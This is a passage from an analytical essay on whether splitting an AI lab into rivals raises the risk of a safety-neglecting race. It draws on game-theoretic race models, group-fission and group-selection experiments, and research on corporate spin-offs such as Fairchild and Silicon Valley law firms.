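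### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains an early and very simple model of how an additional lab affects everyone's risk. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The variable e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, measures how much the teams mind losing to each other.

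When μ is small, skimping on safety is the main way to win. When μ is large, skill usually decides the race. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses

s = μ/(en)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Adding a team lowers s because a team's own chance of winning falls. It has less to lose from a risky AI of its own, while a bit less caution gains it as much ground as before.

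The table uses their formulas, with e = 0.5, to show the chance of disaster.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, three teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, three teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 63% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 9.7% | 14.0% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the risk of disaster is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, which surprised the researchers. Adding a third team usually raises the risk, but it lowers the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

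This exception is unlikely to apply to a lab split. Armstrong and colleagues say that dividing a team would help only in very specific situations, and that the new teams would somehow have to forget each other's capabilities. People who leave a lab know a good deal about what it can do. They may also have left on bad terms, and in the model enmity can add more risk than an extra team does. In the bottom row with μ = 1, raising enmity between two teams from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk from 42% to 67%, more than twice the increase from adding a third team.

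A new lab usually starts behind the leader, too. In the version of the model where teams know only their own capability, the weakest teams choose the least safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human participants who were behind were also more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Participants responded to what their opponent had just done as well. A laboratory game is far simpler than a company's decision to launch a model, but the experiment suggests that founders' good intentions come under the most pressure while they are catching up.

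Armstrong and colleagues' finding that more information about rivals makes a race more dangerous depends on teams choosing only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Suppose tied firms' profits grow 4% a year if both race and 2% a year if both keep pace with safety research. Together they do better by keeping pace if the effective risk from racing is above 2% a year, but that doesn't guarantee that each will hold back. At low risk only racing is stable, at intermediate risk both racing and restraint are, and at high risk racing is not. Restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden, because a firm can build up a larger lead before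 its rival notices, so in this model more information about rivals makes things safer. The model has only two firms, so it can't show what a third would do.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that would prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop, provided the risk is high relative to profits. If the firms can't monitor each other well, the result is a war of attrition.

### Counting labs in a calibrated model

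*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) varies the number of labs directly. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all of them. Gan calculates a hurdle, the reduction in risk needed to persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay.

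| Labs | Hurdle, per month | Computing power on capability research | Months to the end of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The 75% is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the pull of the prize so that three labs choose 50%. The absolute numbers are therefore weak evidence about the real world, but the direction of change is useful.

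Whether an extra lab makes each lab faster or slower depends partly on how Gan counts danger. In the table, the industry's total risk at a given speed is the same however many labs there are, so each lab in a larger field ignores more of the risk it creates. If each lab instead carries a fixed amount of danger of its own, the incentive from the prize peaks at three labs, and with five it is no stronger than with two. Individual labs can then slow down as the field grows, because each one's expected share of the prize shrinks but the value it would keep by surviving doesn't. Total risk still rises from one lab to five in all of Gan's calibrated cases, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

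In Gan's model, each lab has its own computing power, so a new lab adds resources to the industry. A split might instead only divide existing resources. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study that case in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. In their model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety towards speed. Past a critical number of firms, they keep racing even when reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

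### What a cautious extra lab can do

These models mostly assume that labs are alike. A lab founded over safety is supposed to be more careful, which could slow its rivals. UChicago Harris reports that in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that convincingly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down, and that a public project putting safety first could have the same effect. Gan's results are less encouraging. If one of three labs cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two only reduce the share of computing power they spend on it from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction in risk is 27% of what a rule binding all three labs would achieve.

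Gan also shows that small acts of restraint can backfire. If one lab slows slightly, its rivals slow too only when the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each lab would have without it, where N is the number of labs. With two labs, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize must be worth more than 3 times as much, and with four, more than 8 times. So a split that adds a lab makes rivals less likely to slow down when one lab does.

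*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even developers who try to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may decide the outcome. This is called the unilateralist's curse. If each lab has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two labs and 27% with three. People who used to work together probably make similar mistakes, which would make the increase smaller.

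### Does splitting a lab speed up the race?

The case against splitting a lab is that people who used to cooperate now compete, so they move faster and neglect safety. A question on the forum LessWrong, *Is there an analysis of the common consideration that splitting an AI lab into two ...*, sets out this argument and several replies.

One reply is that splitting makes people less productive. In the extreme case, a lab split into individuals working alone would achieve very little. A loss of productivity is plausible in the months after a split, when both labs have lost colleagues and the new one has to rebuild its tools. It is less plausible later if investors give the new lab more money and computing power than its founders had before. In Klepper and Thompson's model, by contrast, the new firm outperforms its parent when the leavers' ideas were better, so splitting could speed up progress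 if the founders knew more about training models as well as about safety. According to the LessWrong post, competition might speed up routine engineering but slow the discovery of new methods, in which case the effect depends on whether powerful AI needs another breakthrough.

Competition may also lead labs to stop publishing their research sooner, which would slow the rest of the world. But in Gan's model, open publication is one of the two things that slow the race, because no lab can get ahead if every finding reaches all of them at once. Secrecy might therefore slow outsiders while making the leading labs race each other harder.

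Labs also compete on safety, to attract researchers and to prepare for regulation, which is the reasoning behind Anthropic's talk of a "race to the top". Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves this out, because safety there only slows a team down. It is easy to add. Suppose a team recovers a fraction r of the ground it loses through caution, through better hires or more trusting customers. When nobody knows anyone's capability, the formula for safety becomes

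s = μ/(en(1 − r))

With three teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, teams choose full safety once r reaches one third, and the 33% chance of disaster disappears. A fairly modest reward for caution could therefore cancel the effect of the third team, but it has to reward safety practice. If customers and recruits respond only to displayed safety, a lab can collect the reward without being any more careful.

The remaining reply is that a rival would have appeared anyway. If so, the split did harm only by bringing competition forward, and it did good if the new lab is more careful than the one that would otherwise have existed. This requires the new lab to take the careless rival's place, perhaps by hiring the same researchers or winning the same customers, rather than compete alongside it. Suppose a careful lab raises the risk by 6 points when it adds to the field and lowers it by 4 when it displaces a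 careless one. The split then reduces expected risk only if displacement is more than 60% likely. That condition is hard to meet where investors are willing to fund many labs at once, because one lab raising money doesn't stop the next from doing so.

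## Experiments on splitting groups and on selection between groups

Models of group splitting depend on assumptions about who leaves together, what a new group takes with it and how rivals react to each other. Experimenters have tested versions of these assumptions on students, beetles, hens and paid volunteers, but none of them studied a company.

### Who wants to leave, and with whom

Hart and Van Vugt (2006), in *From Fault Line to Group Fission*, asked how divisions inside a group, which they call fault lines, affect whether and how it splits. In the strong version of their idea, a fault line makes a group more likely to split after a conflict. In the weak version, the conflict causes the split and the fault line determines who goes with whom.

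In their first study, 92 postgraduates at the University of Southampton imagined sharing a house with five other students. Some read that the housemates got on well, and others read that they had argued about cleaning and noise. In some versions all five housemates were postgraduates, and in others three were undergraduates. The participants also read that a house for three people had come up for rent. Of those who read about arguments, 88.6% wanted to move out with some of the others, compared with 22.9% of those who read that the housemates got on well.

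Participants lost nothing by leaving imaginary housemates, so the next study put money at stake. Each of 104 students played six rounds at a computer in a group of six. In every round, each player had £3 to keep or invest. If at least four players invested, everyone earned £5; otherwise, the investors lost their money. Hart and Van Vugt made up the results, so that some players saw their group succeed in four rounds and others in only two. They also gave players a questionnaire about tastes and opinions, then told them that they resembled either everyone in the group or just two of the others. Then they offered to divide the group into two groups of three.

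A final study, with 46 psychology students, used only failing groups and let the students see who had invested. Two players usually had, and the other three usually hadn't. For half the students, those two were also the only players who resembled them. The other half were told that they resembled everyone.

| Share who wanted to split | Everyone alike | Two alike, three different |
|---|---|---|
| Shared house, no arguments | 20.8% | 25.0% |
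| Shared house, arguments | 90.9% | 86.4% |
| Investment game, mostly successful | 3.7% | 16.0% |
| Investment game, mostly failing | 50.0% | 53.8% |
| Investment game, mostly failing, free riders visible | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Conflict had a large effect, but fault lines had no significant effect, even when all the free riders were on the other side of the fault line. The samples were small, though. With 23 students in each half, the last study would more often than not have missed a real increase from 70% to 90%.

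Fault lines did affect whom people chose to leave with. Hart and Van Vugt told everyone that a split was coming and asked them to pick two people to go with. There were ten possible pairs, so each would be picked 10% of the time by chance. In the shared house, 80% of students picked the two fellow postgraduates when the others were undergraduates, and 14% picked the same two when everyone was a postgraduate. In the first investment game, the corresponding figures were 84.3% and 7.5%.

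In the last study, the two players with the best record of paying in were the same for both halves of the students. Among students who had been told that they resembled everyone, so that only the record set those two apart, 21.7% picked them. When the two were also the only players who resembled the student choosing, 69.6% did. A good record seems to have had only a weak effect on a student's choice unless the players with that record also resembled the student.

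This is the finding that applies best to a large company, because people planning to leave one also have to decide whom to ask. It supports the idea of an assortative split and suggests that founders may choose each other more for shared opinions than for records of careful work. In a company of thousands, though, would-be founders can ask only people they know, so the team will also share a department, a manager or a set of friends.

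The result about who wants to leave is harder to apply. Students were reacting to shirking, while a dispute over AI safety is about opinions and sometimes values. Hart and Van Vugt expect political parties and churches to split mainly over opinions, and they think a severe enough conflict could turn a weak fault line into a strong one. In a dispute over opinions, the conflict is hard to separate from the division, because the disagreement determines who is on each side. Still, the experiments give no reason to think that a lab is about to split just because it has a distinct group of safety researchers. Something has to go wrong first, such as the loss of influence that drives managers out in Klepper and Thompson's model.

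After the split in the last study, students played three more rounds in groups of three, and the share of rounds in which they invested rose from 63% to 85%. Hart and Van Vugt conclude that splitting helps to control free riding. However, they had no comparison group that kept playing in sixes, and they concede that players may have felt more identifiable. If small size did produce the improvement, an offspring lab could lose it by growing to several thousand staff.

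### Breeding groups of beetles

Hart and Van Vugt's groups split once, but testing whether groups pass on traits requires several generations of groups. Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, used populations of flour beetles for this. Every 37 days he selected among whole populations, favouring those with the most adults in one set and those with the fewest in another. In a control set, selection acted only on individuals within each population.

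The selected populations responded within three or four generations and at times differed from the controls by more than 200%. The controls shrank from over 200 adults to around 50. Selection within the controls favoured beetles with traits that benefited the individual but reduced the size of the group.

The response shows that population size was heritable at the group level. If new populations had not resembled the ones they came from, favouring large ones would have had no effect. The controls also show that a group trait can decline when nothing selects between groups. A lab's willingness to delay a launch could decline in the same way if the lab keeps promoting people who push for speed and customers don't care.

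Selection between groups acts on the differences between them, and the way new groups form affects how large those differences are. In mathematical models, much more genetic difference between groups persists when the founders of each new group all come from one existing group than when they come from a mixture of many. Mixing pulls every new group towards the average, while founders from a single group carry its peculiarities forward and chance adds new ones.

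Suppose every new group starts with 12 people picked at random, and the share of safety-minded members stays the same as each group grows. If the founders come from a mix of groups, about 8% of the total variance lies between groups in every generation. If they all come from a single group, the between-group share is 8% after one round of founding, 16% after two and 35% after five. Deliberate sorting, as in an assortative split, would raise that share much faster.

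Anthropic's founders had all worked at OpenAI, so its founding resembles the single-group case. A lab whose founders come from several companies is closer to the mixture. But a lab that recruits from the whole industry becomes a mixture even if its founders came from one place.

*Populational heritability* (2000) describes experiments in which beetles migrated in varying numbers, in both directions, between thriving and weaker groups. To measure inheritance in groups of mixed parentage, the researchers compared the average of each offspring group with a weighted average of its parent groups. One could do the same for labs. If nine founders come from a lab where 20% of staff are safety-minded and three from a lab where 40% are, the expected starting point is 25%. Over many such labs, the slope of the line relating offspring to parents would measure heritability. A slope of 0.4 would mean that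 when parents are 10 points above average, their offspring tend to be 4 points above it.

With only a handful of splits, any such line would be close to guesswork. A beetle also keeps its genes for life and passes them to its offspring, whereas an employee can change her mind or leave, and her replacement doesn't inherit her views. Wade chose which populations counted as successful and applied the same rule every time, but investors and customers don't follow one fixed rule.

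### Hens, soil and worms

Wade's selection ran against what was good for individual beetles, and an experiment with hens shows the same conflict in a setting closer to a workplace. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, an essay by the biologist David Sloan Wilson, describes how the animal breeder William Muir tried to increase egg production among hens in shared cages. He bred one line from the most productive hen in each cage and another from all the hens in the most productive cages.

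When Muir bred from the most productive individual hens, egg production fell. The top hen in a cage had often succeeded by bullying the others, and after six generations the birds plucked and killed each other. Breeding from the most productive cages instead raised production by 160%, also over six generations. The hens in each cage were sisters in both lines, so kinship alone doesn't explain the difference.

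For an AI lab, the closest parallel is promotion. An engineer may ship the most features because she leaves the testing to her colleagues, and a company that promotes its top shippers would reward a habit that slows everyone else. The effect could appear sooner in a company than in hens, because employees learn what gets rewarded within months, while hens can pass on aggression only by breeding. Muir's experiment is less informative about splits, because he bred from whole cages, while a departing faction is only part of a lab and usually not a typical part.

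Wilson also ran an experiment with William Swenson in which the groups were communities of soil microbes. They grew a small plant, *Arabidopsis*, in pots of sterilised soil, adding to each pot six grams of live soil from one well-mixed batch. Once the plants had grown, they started one new set of pots with soil from under the largest plants and another with soil from under the smallest. Over repeated rounds the two lines diverged. The pots had started out almost identical, with millions of microbes in each, but some grew a mat of algae and others didn't. These differences were passed on to the next pots.

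This runs against a standard argument for doubting group selection, that groups differ too little and are replaced too slowly for selection between them to matter much. Lecture slides from the University of Utah present this argument but also report that group selection among flour beetles was stronger than models predicted, which they attribute to a hidden assumption in the models about how genes act. Wilson argues that the models add up the effects of separate genes, while members of real groups interact, so small differences in membership can produce large differences in what the group does.

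People in a company interact too. For example, a committee of ten might stop a launch if at least three members object. If only safety-minded members ever object and the committee is a random sample of staff, it can stop a launch about 32% of the time when 20% of staff are safety-minded, and 83% of the time when 40% are. Doubling their share more than doubles their power. Two labs with fairly similar staff could therefore behave very differently, and counting safety-minded employees may understate how far an offspring lab differs from its parent. It may also understate drift, because a modest fall in their share can leave the committee with too few objectors to stop a launch.

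Wilson has long advocated group selection, and his essay reports a review by Charles Goodnight, a former student of Wade's, in which every laboratory experiment found an effect. Later results were less uniform. Bashey and Lively (2009) selected groups of nematode worms for high or low numbers and got a significant response in only one of three experiments. Selection between groups can evidently work in a laboratory, but not every time, even when the experimenter controls the conditions.

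### Choosing between safe and unsafe development

Unlike hens in separate cages, labs can also watch their rivals and adjust. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han studied this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies developing a technology.

In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, and an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, whatever the rival did. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, multiplied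 by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Players chose unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum was 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. Before collecting data, Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. The researchers added the 10% condition later, and 69% of its players were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% condition, so the comparison between those two conditions is also weak evidence.

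The rules help to explain why a maximum risk of 90% deterred so few people. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe round in a nine-round race is enough to win. It carries only a 10% chance of a setback and is worth about 99 points on average, against 59 if both players stay safe throughout. It is debatable whether a single lapse would give an AI lab a similar advantage, since one skipped test seldom wins a market.

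The rival's last move did predict unsafe choices. In one of the simpler statistical models, the odds of an unsafe choice were 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. But in Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being generally less safe than others, the estimate is much smaller and narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks.

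The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker still. Players who were further ahead chose unsafe less often only if they had played safe in the previous round, an effect that was significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). After an unsafe choice, the estimates suggest that players who were further ahead were more likely to choose unsafe again. So the experiment gives only slight support to the worry that a new lab will cut corners while it is catching up.

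The result about rivals is more likely to apply to real labs, because their executives do cite what competitors are doing. If it does apply, a lab founded over safety might stay careful only as long as its rivals look careful. But in a firm of thousands, many people have a say in a launch, so the decision may be slower and less imitative than one person's click. Also, an unsafe winner in the game lost only their own earnings, whereas a catastrophe in the racing models harms everyone.

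Players whose first choice was unsafe had about 1.3 times the odds of choosing unsafe later, although the effect weakens once the analysis accounts for how the race went. The first decision had a lasting influence, but on one person over about ten rounds, whereas a lab also takes on new staff.

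## What spin-off firms in other industries inherit from their parents

Thousands of companies outside AI began as spin-offs (also called spin-outs), whose founders left one firm to start another in the same business. In many innovative industries, spin-offs make up a fifth or more of new firms. Researchers have traced enough of them to measure what a new firm takes from its parent and how the departure affects the parent. Most spin-offs are smaller than a lab split, often with only two or three founders, and the statistics rarely separate factions that left in protest from friends who left to make money.

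### Five regularities

Klepper and Thompson built their model of disagreement to explain five patterns that recur across industries.

| Pattern | Where it appears | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| The rate of spin-offs rises until a firm is about 14 years old, then falls | Cars, lasers, semiconductors, law firms | Disk drives, tyres |
| Firms have more spin-offs around the time another company buys them | Cars, biotechnology, lasers, semiconductors | Biotechnology and semiconductors, if the buyer is already in the industry |
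| Better firms have more spin-offs | Cars, tyres, semiconductors, disk drives, lasers | Within one type of laser, a firm's record made no difference |
| Better firms have better spin-offs | Cars, tyres, semiconductors, disk drives, law firms | Lasers; studies of disk drives disagree |
| Spin-offs do better than other new firms | Cars, disk drives, lasers, medical devices, tyres, wine | None noted |

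A new chief executive, like a takeover, tends to lead to more spin-offs. This was true of semiconductor firms that hired one from outside and of Danish firms of all kinds whose chief executive had recently changed. On the usual timing, OpenAI, founded in 2015, has not yet reached its peak years for spin-offs, but a lab that grows this fast may not follow the same timing as a car maker.

Good firms might have more spin-offs simply because they employ more people who could leave. Two research teams tested this in the disk drive industry by controlling for the number of drives each firm made, and firms with better technology still had more spin-offs. It is less clear why good firms have better spin-offs. Founders may learn something valuable at the parent firm, which would be inheritance, or good firms may hire able people who would have succeeded anyway.

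### Fairchild and its offspring

The closest precedent for a leading lab that keeps splitting comes from semiconductors. In 1957 eight of the most talented employees of Shockley Semiconductor Laboratories left and founded Fairchild Semiconductor with money from a defence contractor. *Who Leaves, to Go Where, and Does It Matter?* (Campbell, Ganco and colleagues, 2009) reports that the eight first tried to have William Shockley replaced, then offered themselves as a team to his rivals. They started their own company only when they realised that another established firm might constrain them in the same way.

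Fairchild co-invented the integrated circuit and led the industry alongside Texas Instruments. It went on to have 24 spin-offs. Two of these, National and Intel, had the next-highest totals, with nine and six spin-offs of their own.

People left Fairchild for different reasons over the years. In 1961 two groups left to make integrated circuits because Gordon Moore, Fairchild's head of research, had not seen their full potential. Charles Sporck, the head of production, left for National in 1967 over a lack of recognition and meagre stock options. In 1968 Moore left with Robert Noyce, who ran the company, and founded Intel, partly because Fairchild could not turn its new products into sales. Jerry Sanders, the head of marketing, founded AMD in 1969 after clashing with a boss whom the owners had brought in from Motorola.

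Technique clearly passed from firm to firm in this line, but grievances did not. Moore recalled that one early group of leavers took Fairchild's manufacturing "recipes" with them. The disputes over circuits, stock options and a new boss had little in common, and Intel's founders were not continuing the quarrel that had driven people out of Shockley's laboratory. If AI labs follow the same course, people with no particular view on safety may one day leave Anthropic over pay or products and take its training methods with them.

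Fairchild produced more spin-offs than any other semiconductor firm in Silicon Valley, but it failed to sustain its own growth and ceased to exist as an independent producer in 1987. The departures were partly a symptom of existing problems, which Klepper and Thompson trace to control by a distant owner and the separation of research from manufacturing. According to Campbell and colleagues, Moore learned from this and made it extremely difficult for Intel employees to start their own companies.

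### What the offspring take with them

Phillips (2002) measured inheritance more systematically in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, using an annual legal directory to follow 513 law partnerships in Silicon Valley from 1946 to 1996. He counted a new firm as the offspring of another if at least one founder had worked at that other firm in the previous three years, and 137 firms met this definition. He counted a firm as failed if it dropped out of the directory or shrank to a single lawyer.

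In their first six years, spin-off law firms failed at a rate about 38% lower than comparable firms whose founders had no recent Silicon Valley experience, but the advantage then disappeared. The failure rate was also 56% lower for firms founded by name partners, the senior lawyers after whom a firm is named, than for firms founded by associates, who are salaried junior lawyers. Firms founded by name partners also resembled their parents more closely in the areas of law they covered and the number of associates per partner.

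A name partner takes clients and contacts as well as routines, the habitual ways a firm organises its work. Phillips had no reliable data on clients, which makes these effects hard to separate, but one result does point to routines. Lower-ranked founders benefited from having worked at a large firm, while former name partners of large firms did worse, if anything. A shortage of clients is unlikely to explain this, because name partners should have brought the most. Phillips suggests they also brought the procedures of a big, bureaucratic firm, which a small one doesn't need. He concludes that founders pass on routines whether or not they are useful.

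The same may be true of new labs. Researchers who leave a large lab because it rushes its launches could still bring with them its launch calendar, its way of setting targets and its habit of treating a missed launch date as a failure, because those are the only procedures they know.

Firms with founders from two or more parents failed more often than those with a single parent, perhaps because the founders had to reconcile different ways of working. But only 19 firms had more than one parent, and the result is borderline significant. Firms whose parents had recently failed were more than twice as likely to fail in a given year. This could be because they had bad routines, a lack of clients to bring along, or weak lawyers.

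Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues (2004), in *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance*, studied know-how more directly, using data on the disk-drive industry from 1977 to 1997. The more capable a parent was when its employees left, the more capable their spin-out was and the more likely it was to survive. Parents that were strong both in technology and at entering new markets early had fewer spin-outs than parents that were strong in only one. This suggests that a lab that is good at only one of research and releasing products early would lose more people to new labs than a lab that is good at both.

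An earlier version of the paper, *Knowledge Transfer through Congenital Learning* (Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues, 2002), also reports that spin-outs were more likely to survive than other entrants. But Franco and Filson, studying the same industry, found that spin-offs of technologically stronger parents survived no longer than others, and possibly for less time. So the evidence that spin-offs inherit their parents' technology is stronger than the evidence that this inheritance helps them survive.

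If each generation of firms copies the last, the firms in an industry should grow more alike. Phillips compares this to inbreeding, which reduces variety fastest in small populations. AI labs that descend from OpenAI may be technically similar for this reason.

### What a split does to the parent

In Phillips's study, a law firm's failure rate rose more than fourfold just after a lawyer left to found a new firm. The effect faded by about a tenth a year, so after five years the failure rate was still about two and a half times what it would otherwise have been. These figures control for the number of lawyers of each rank who left for any reason, so they reflect more than the loss of staff.

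The damage depended heavily on how much the two firms' work overlapped. The parent's failure rate was about 1.5 times as high when the new firm practised in up to a quarter of the parent's areas of law, and roughly seven times as high when it practised in more than half of them.

Lawyers may have been leaving firms that were already failing. Phillips tested this by predicting each firm's risk of failure from its size, age and other characteristics, then checking whether riskier firms had more offspring. The relation was positive but not statistically significant. Only 97 firms in that analysis had offspring, so he could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the fourfold figure may include some damage that came before the split.

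Campbell and colleagues used census records on law firms in ten American states and compared people who left for a spin-out with people who left for an established firm. Each person who left for a spin-out cost the parent $269 in annual revenue per employee, less than half a percent of the average. People who joined established firms caused no significant loss. The average hides large differences by pay:

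| Pay of the person leaving for a spin-out | Loss of annual revenue at a firm of 85 people |
|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | No significant loss |
| $100,000 to $300,000 | About $193,000 |
| $300,000 to $5 million | About $1 million |

Highly paid lawyers were less likely to leave their firms, but those who left were more likely to join a spin-out. For a 35-year-old man with ten years at the firm, raising his pay from $100,000 to $300,000 cut his chance of leaving in a given year from 5.8% to 3.8%. If he did leave, his chance of joining a spin-out rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. Splits are therefore rarer than ordinary resignations, but they disproportionately involve the people who matter most to the parent.

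Law may be an unusually fragile business because clients often follow their lawyer. *High-Performer Mobility to Entrepreneurship and Parent-Firm Performance* (Gjerløv-Juel and Dahl, 2022) covers the top quarter of earners at each of 30,911 firms with at least ten employees, across the whole Danish private sector, from 2000 to 2013. Only about 2% of those who left went to a spin-off, and losing high earners to any destination shortened a firm's expected survival. Spin-offs did extra harm mainly when the people who left for them had been at the parent for a long time. In law, accounting and similar industries, the effect of long service was about twice as strong as in the full sample. The size of the spin-off mattered less, and its effect on survival disappeared after controlling for length of service.

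Gjerløv-Juel and Dahl also found that growing firms lost more high earners to spin-offs, which is evidence against the idea that people mostly leave failing firms.

These results suggest that a split would damage an AI lab most if senior, long-serving people left to set up in the same business. The founders of a lab that was started over safety and trains large models fit that description if they held senior posts for several years. However, no firm in Phillips's study had more than 500 lawyers, and he warns that the harm to parents may be limited to small and medium-sized firms. A big AI lab also has computing power, investors and a product that customers can keep using after a researcher leaves. A parent can recover its revenue without regaining its earlier balance of opinion among staff, and none of the three studies of harm to parents tracked the views of the people who stayed.

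### Skills and values

Almost everything these researchers measured concerns skill or commercial success, such as technology, areas of practice, survival and revenue. Concern for safety is closer to a value, because it affects what a firm will give up when safety conflicts with other goals. A spin-off can inherit its parent's skills without its values, or the reverse.

*Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality* (Phillips, 2005) is a rare attempt to trace the inheritance of something closer to a value. It found that founders of new law firms were more likely to promote women to prominent positions if they came from firms with a long history of women in leadership, and less likely if they came from firms where women had long been subordinates. The effect was stronger for founders who had ranked lower at the parent firm and for those who organised work much as the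 parent had.

Phillips offers two explanations. Founders may copy routines that help or hold back women, such as how partners hand out work, without thinking about gender. Or the people they worked alongside may have shaped whether they see women as natural leaders. He did not trace specific routines, so he cannot fully separate the two, but the effect was stronger in firms organised like their parents, which supports the first.

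If spin-offs inherit their parents' routines, founders can pass on an outcome they don't want. Phillips describes how copying a parent's generous family leave might slow women's promotion, because some firms hold the leave against those who take it. He cites earlier research in which the law firms with the most family-friendly policies had the worst records of making women partners. A written safety policy could mislead outsiders in the same way. If a lab copied its parent's rule that any employee may halt a launch, but also its habit of not promoting those who do, the lab would look cautious even though hardly anyone would use the rule.

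The founders of a safety-founded lab say they left because of how the old lab treated risk, whereas the founders Phillips studied had not left because of how their old firms treated women. Most of the evidence on whether founders carry over the trait they objected to is about disagreements over products. Spectra-Physics, a laser maker, studied how to shrink its helium-neon laser but decided not to do it. A research manager who thought the idea was more promising than the company did left with two others and founded Uniphase, which developed the hand-held scanner.

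Uniphase kept its founding idea, but it also sold that idea. An AI lab has no similar commercial reason to stay cautious about launches unless customers will pay for caution, so the success of dissenters who founded laser and car companies is weak evidence that safety-minded founders will hold to their views.

### How long the founders' model lasts

Sociologists on the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies studied young technology firms in Silicon Valley and each founder's "blueprint" for relations with employees, broadly what should attach them to the firm and how it should manage them. Phillips cites Baron, Hannan and Burton, who worked on the project, and others for the view that a firm's structure at its founding substantially influences its later structure.

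In *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) argue that changing a young firm's blueprint destabilises it, as does replacing its founding chief executive with an outsider. They argue that changing the blueprint is more destabilising because the blueprint is more closely tied to the firm's identity. They examine how both changes affect survival, stock market listings and financial valuations.

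If they are right, a lab that abandons its founding model harms itself, and expecting that harm would help to limit drift. But people notice changes to an employment model sooner than changes to a safety commitment. Staff learn about a new promotion system within weeks. They may never learn that a team skipped a test, and no one can see whether a lab will keep a promise to delay a dangerous launch until such a launch comes up.

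How much a lab would lose by dropping its commitment also depends on how many employees joined because of it, and ordinary hiring soon makes them a minority. Dropping the commitment would offend most of the staff at a small, young lab but a much smaller share at a large one, unless the founders had taught the newcomers to care about it.

### The firms missing from the samples

Klepper and Thompson's case histories cover leading or representative spin-offs, whose founders had usually been right about something their employer rejected. People who quit over a bad idea and went bankrupt seldom appear in industrial histories. The cases are good evidence that many successful spin-offs follow a disagreement, but they cannot show how often a disagreement leads to one.

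Phillips's directory includes firms that failed, which makes his evidence on survival more trustworthy. However, he does not count a lawyer who left to practise alone and never found a partner as having founded a firm. Of the 137 offspring, 74 (54%) failed, compared with 69% of the other firms. The raw gap is hard to interpret because the offspring were younger on average and had less time to fail, so his estimates compare failure rates at similar ages.

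Leaving out firms that closed can also hide harm to parents. Campbell and colleagues excluded any firm that closed in the year of a split or the next, so their figures miss splits that quickly destroyed the parent and probably understate the losses. The same problem seems to have affected the Danish results on sales. Firms that lost long-serving high earners were more likely to close, yet those that stayed open had higher sales. Gjerløv-Juel and Dahl suspect that the worst-hit firms had already closed, so they rely on survival rather than sales.

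Founding traits can also look more durable than they are if firms that change them fail more often. In a hypothetical group of 100 young firms, half keep their founders' model and half change it. If 20% of the first half and 40% of the second fail, 70 firms survive, and 40 of them (57%) have kept the model. A study of only the survivors would overstate how often firms keep their founders' model. It would understate this if keeping the model were riskier, as it might be for a lab whose founders had promised to give up revenue for safety.

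Investors decide which factions at AI labs become visible, because researchers who wanted to leave over safety but could not raise the money for computing power founded no lab that could be studied. Some will have stayed where they were, and others will have joined an existing lab, where their concern could spread only by horizontal copying.

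## How villages and churches split, and how sects turn into churches

A faction at an AI lab needs investors before it can found its own lab, but villagers can leave with little more than their families, and anthropologists have recorded many such departures. Churches have also split often enough for sociologists to count the cases and look for causes.

### Who leaves a village together

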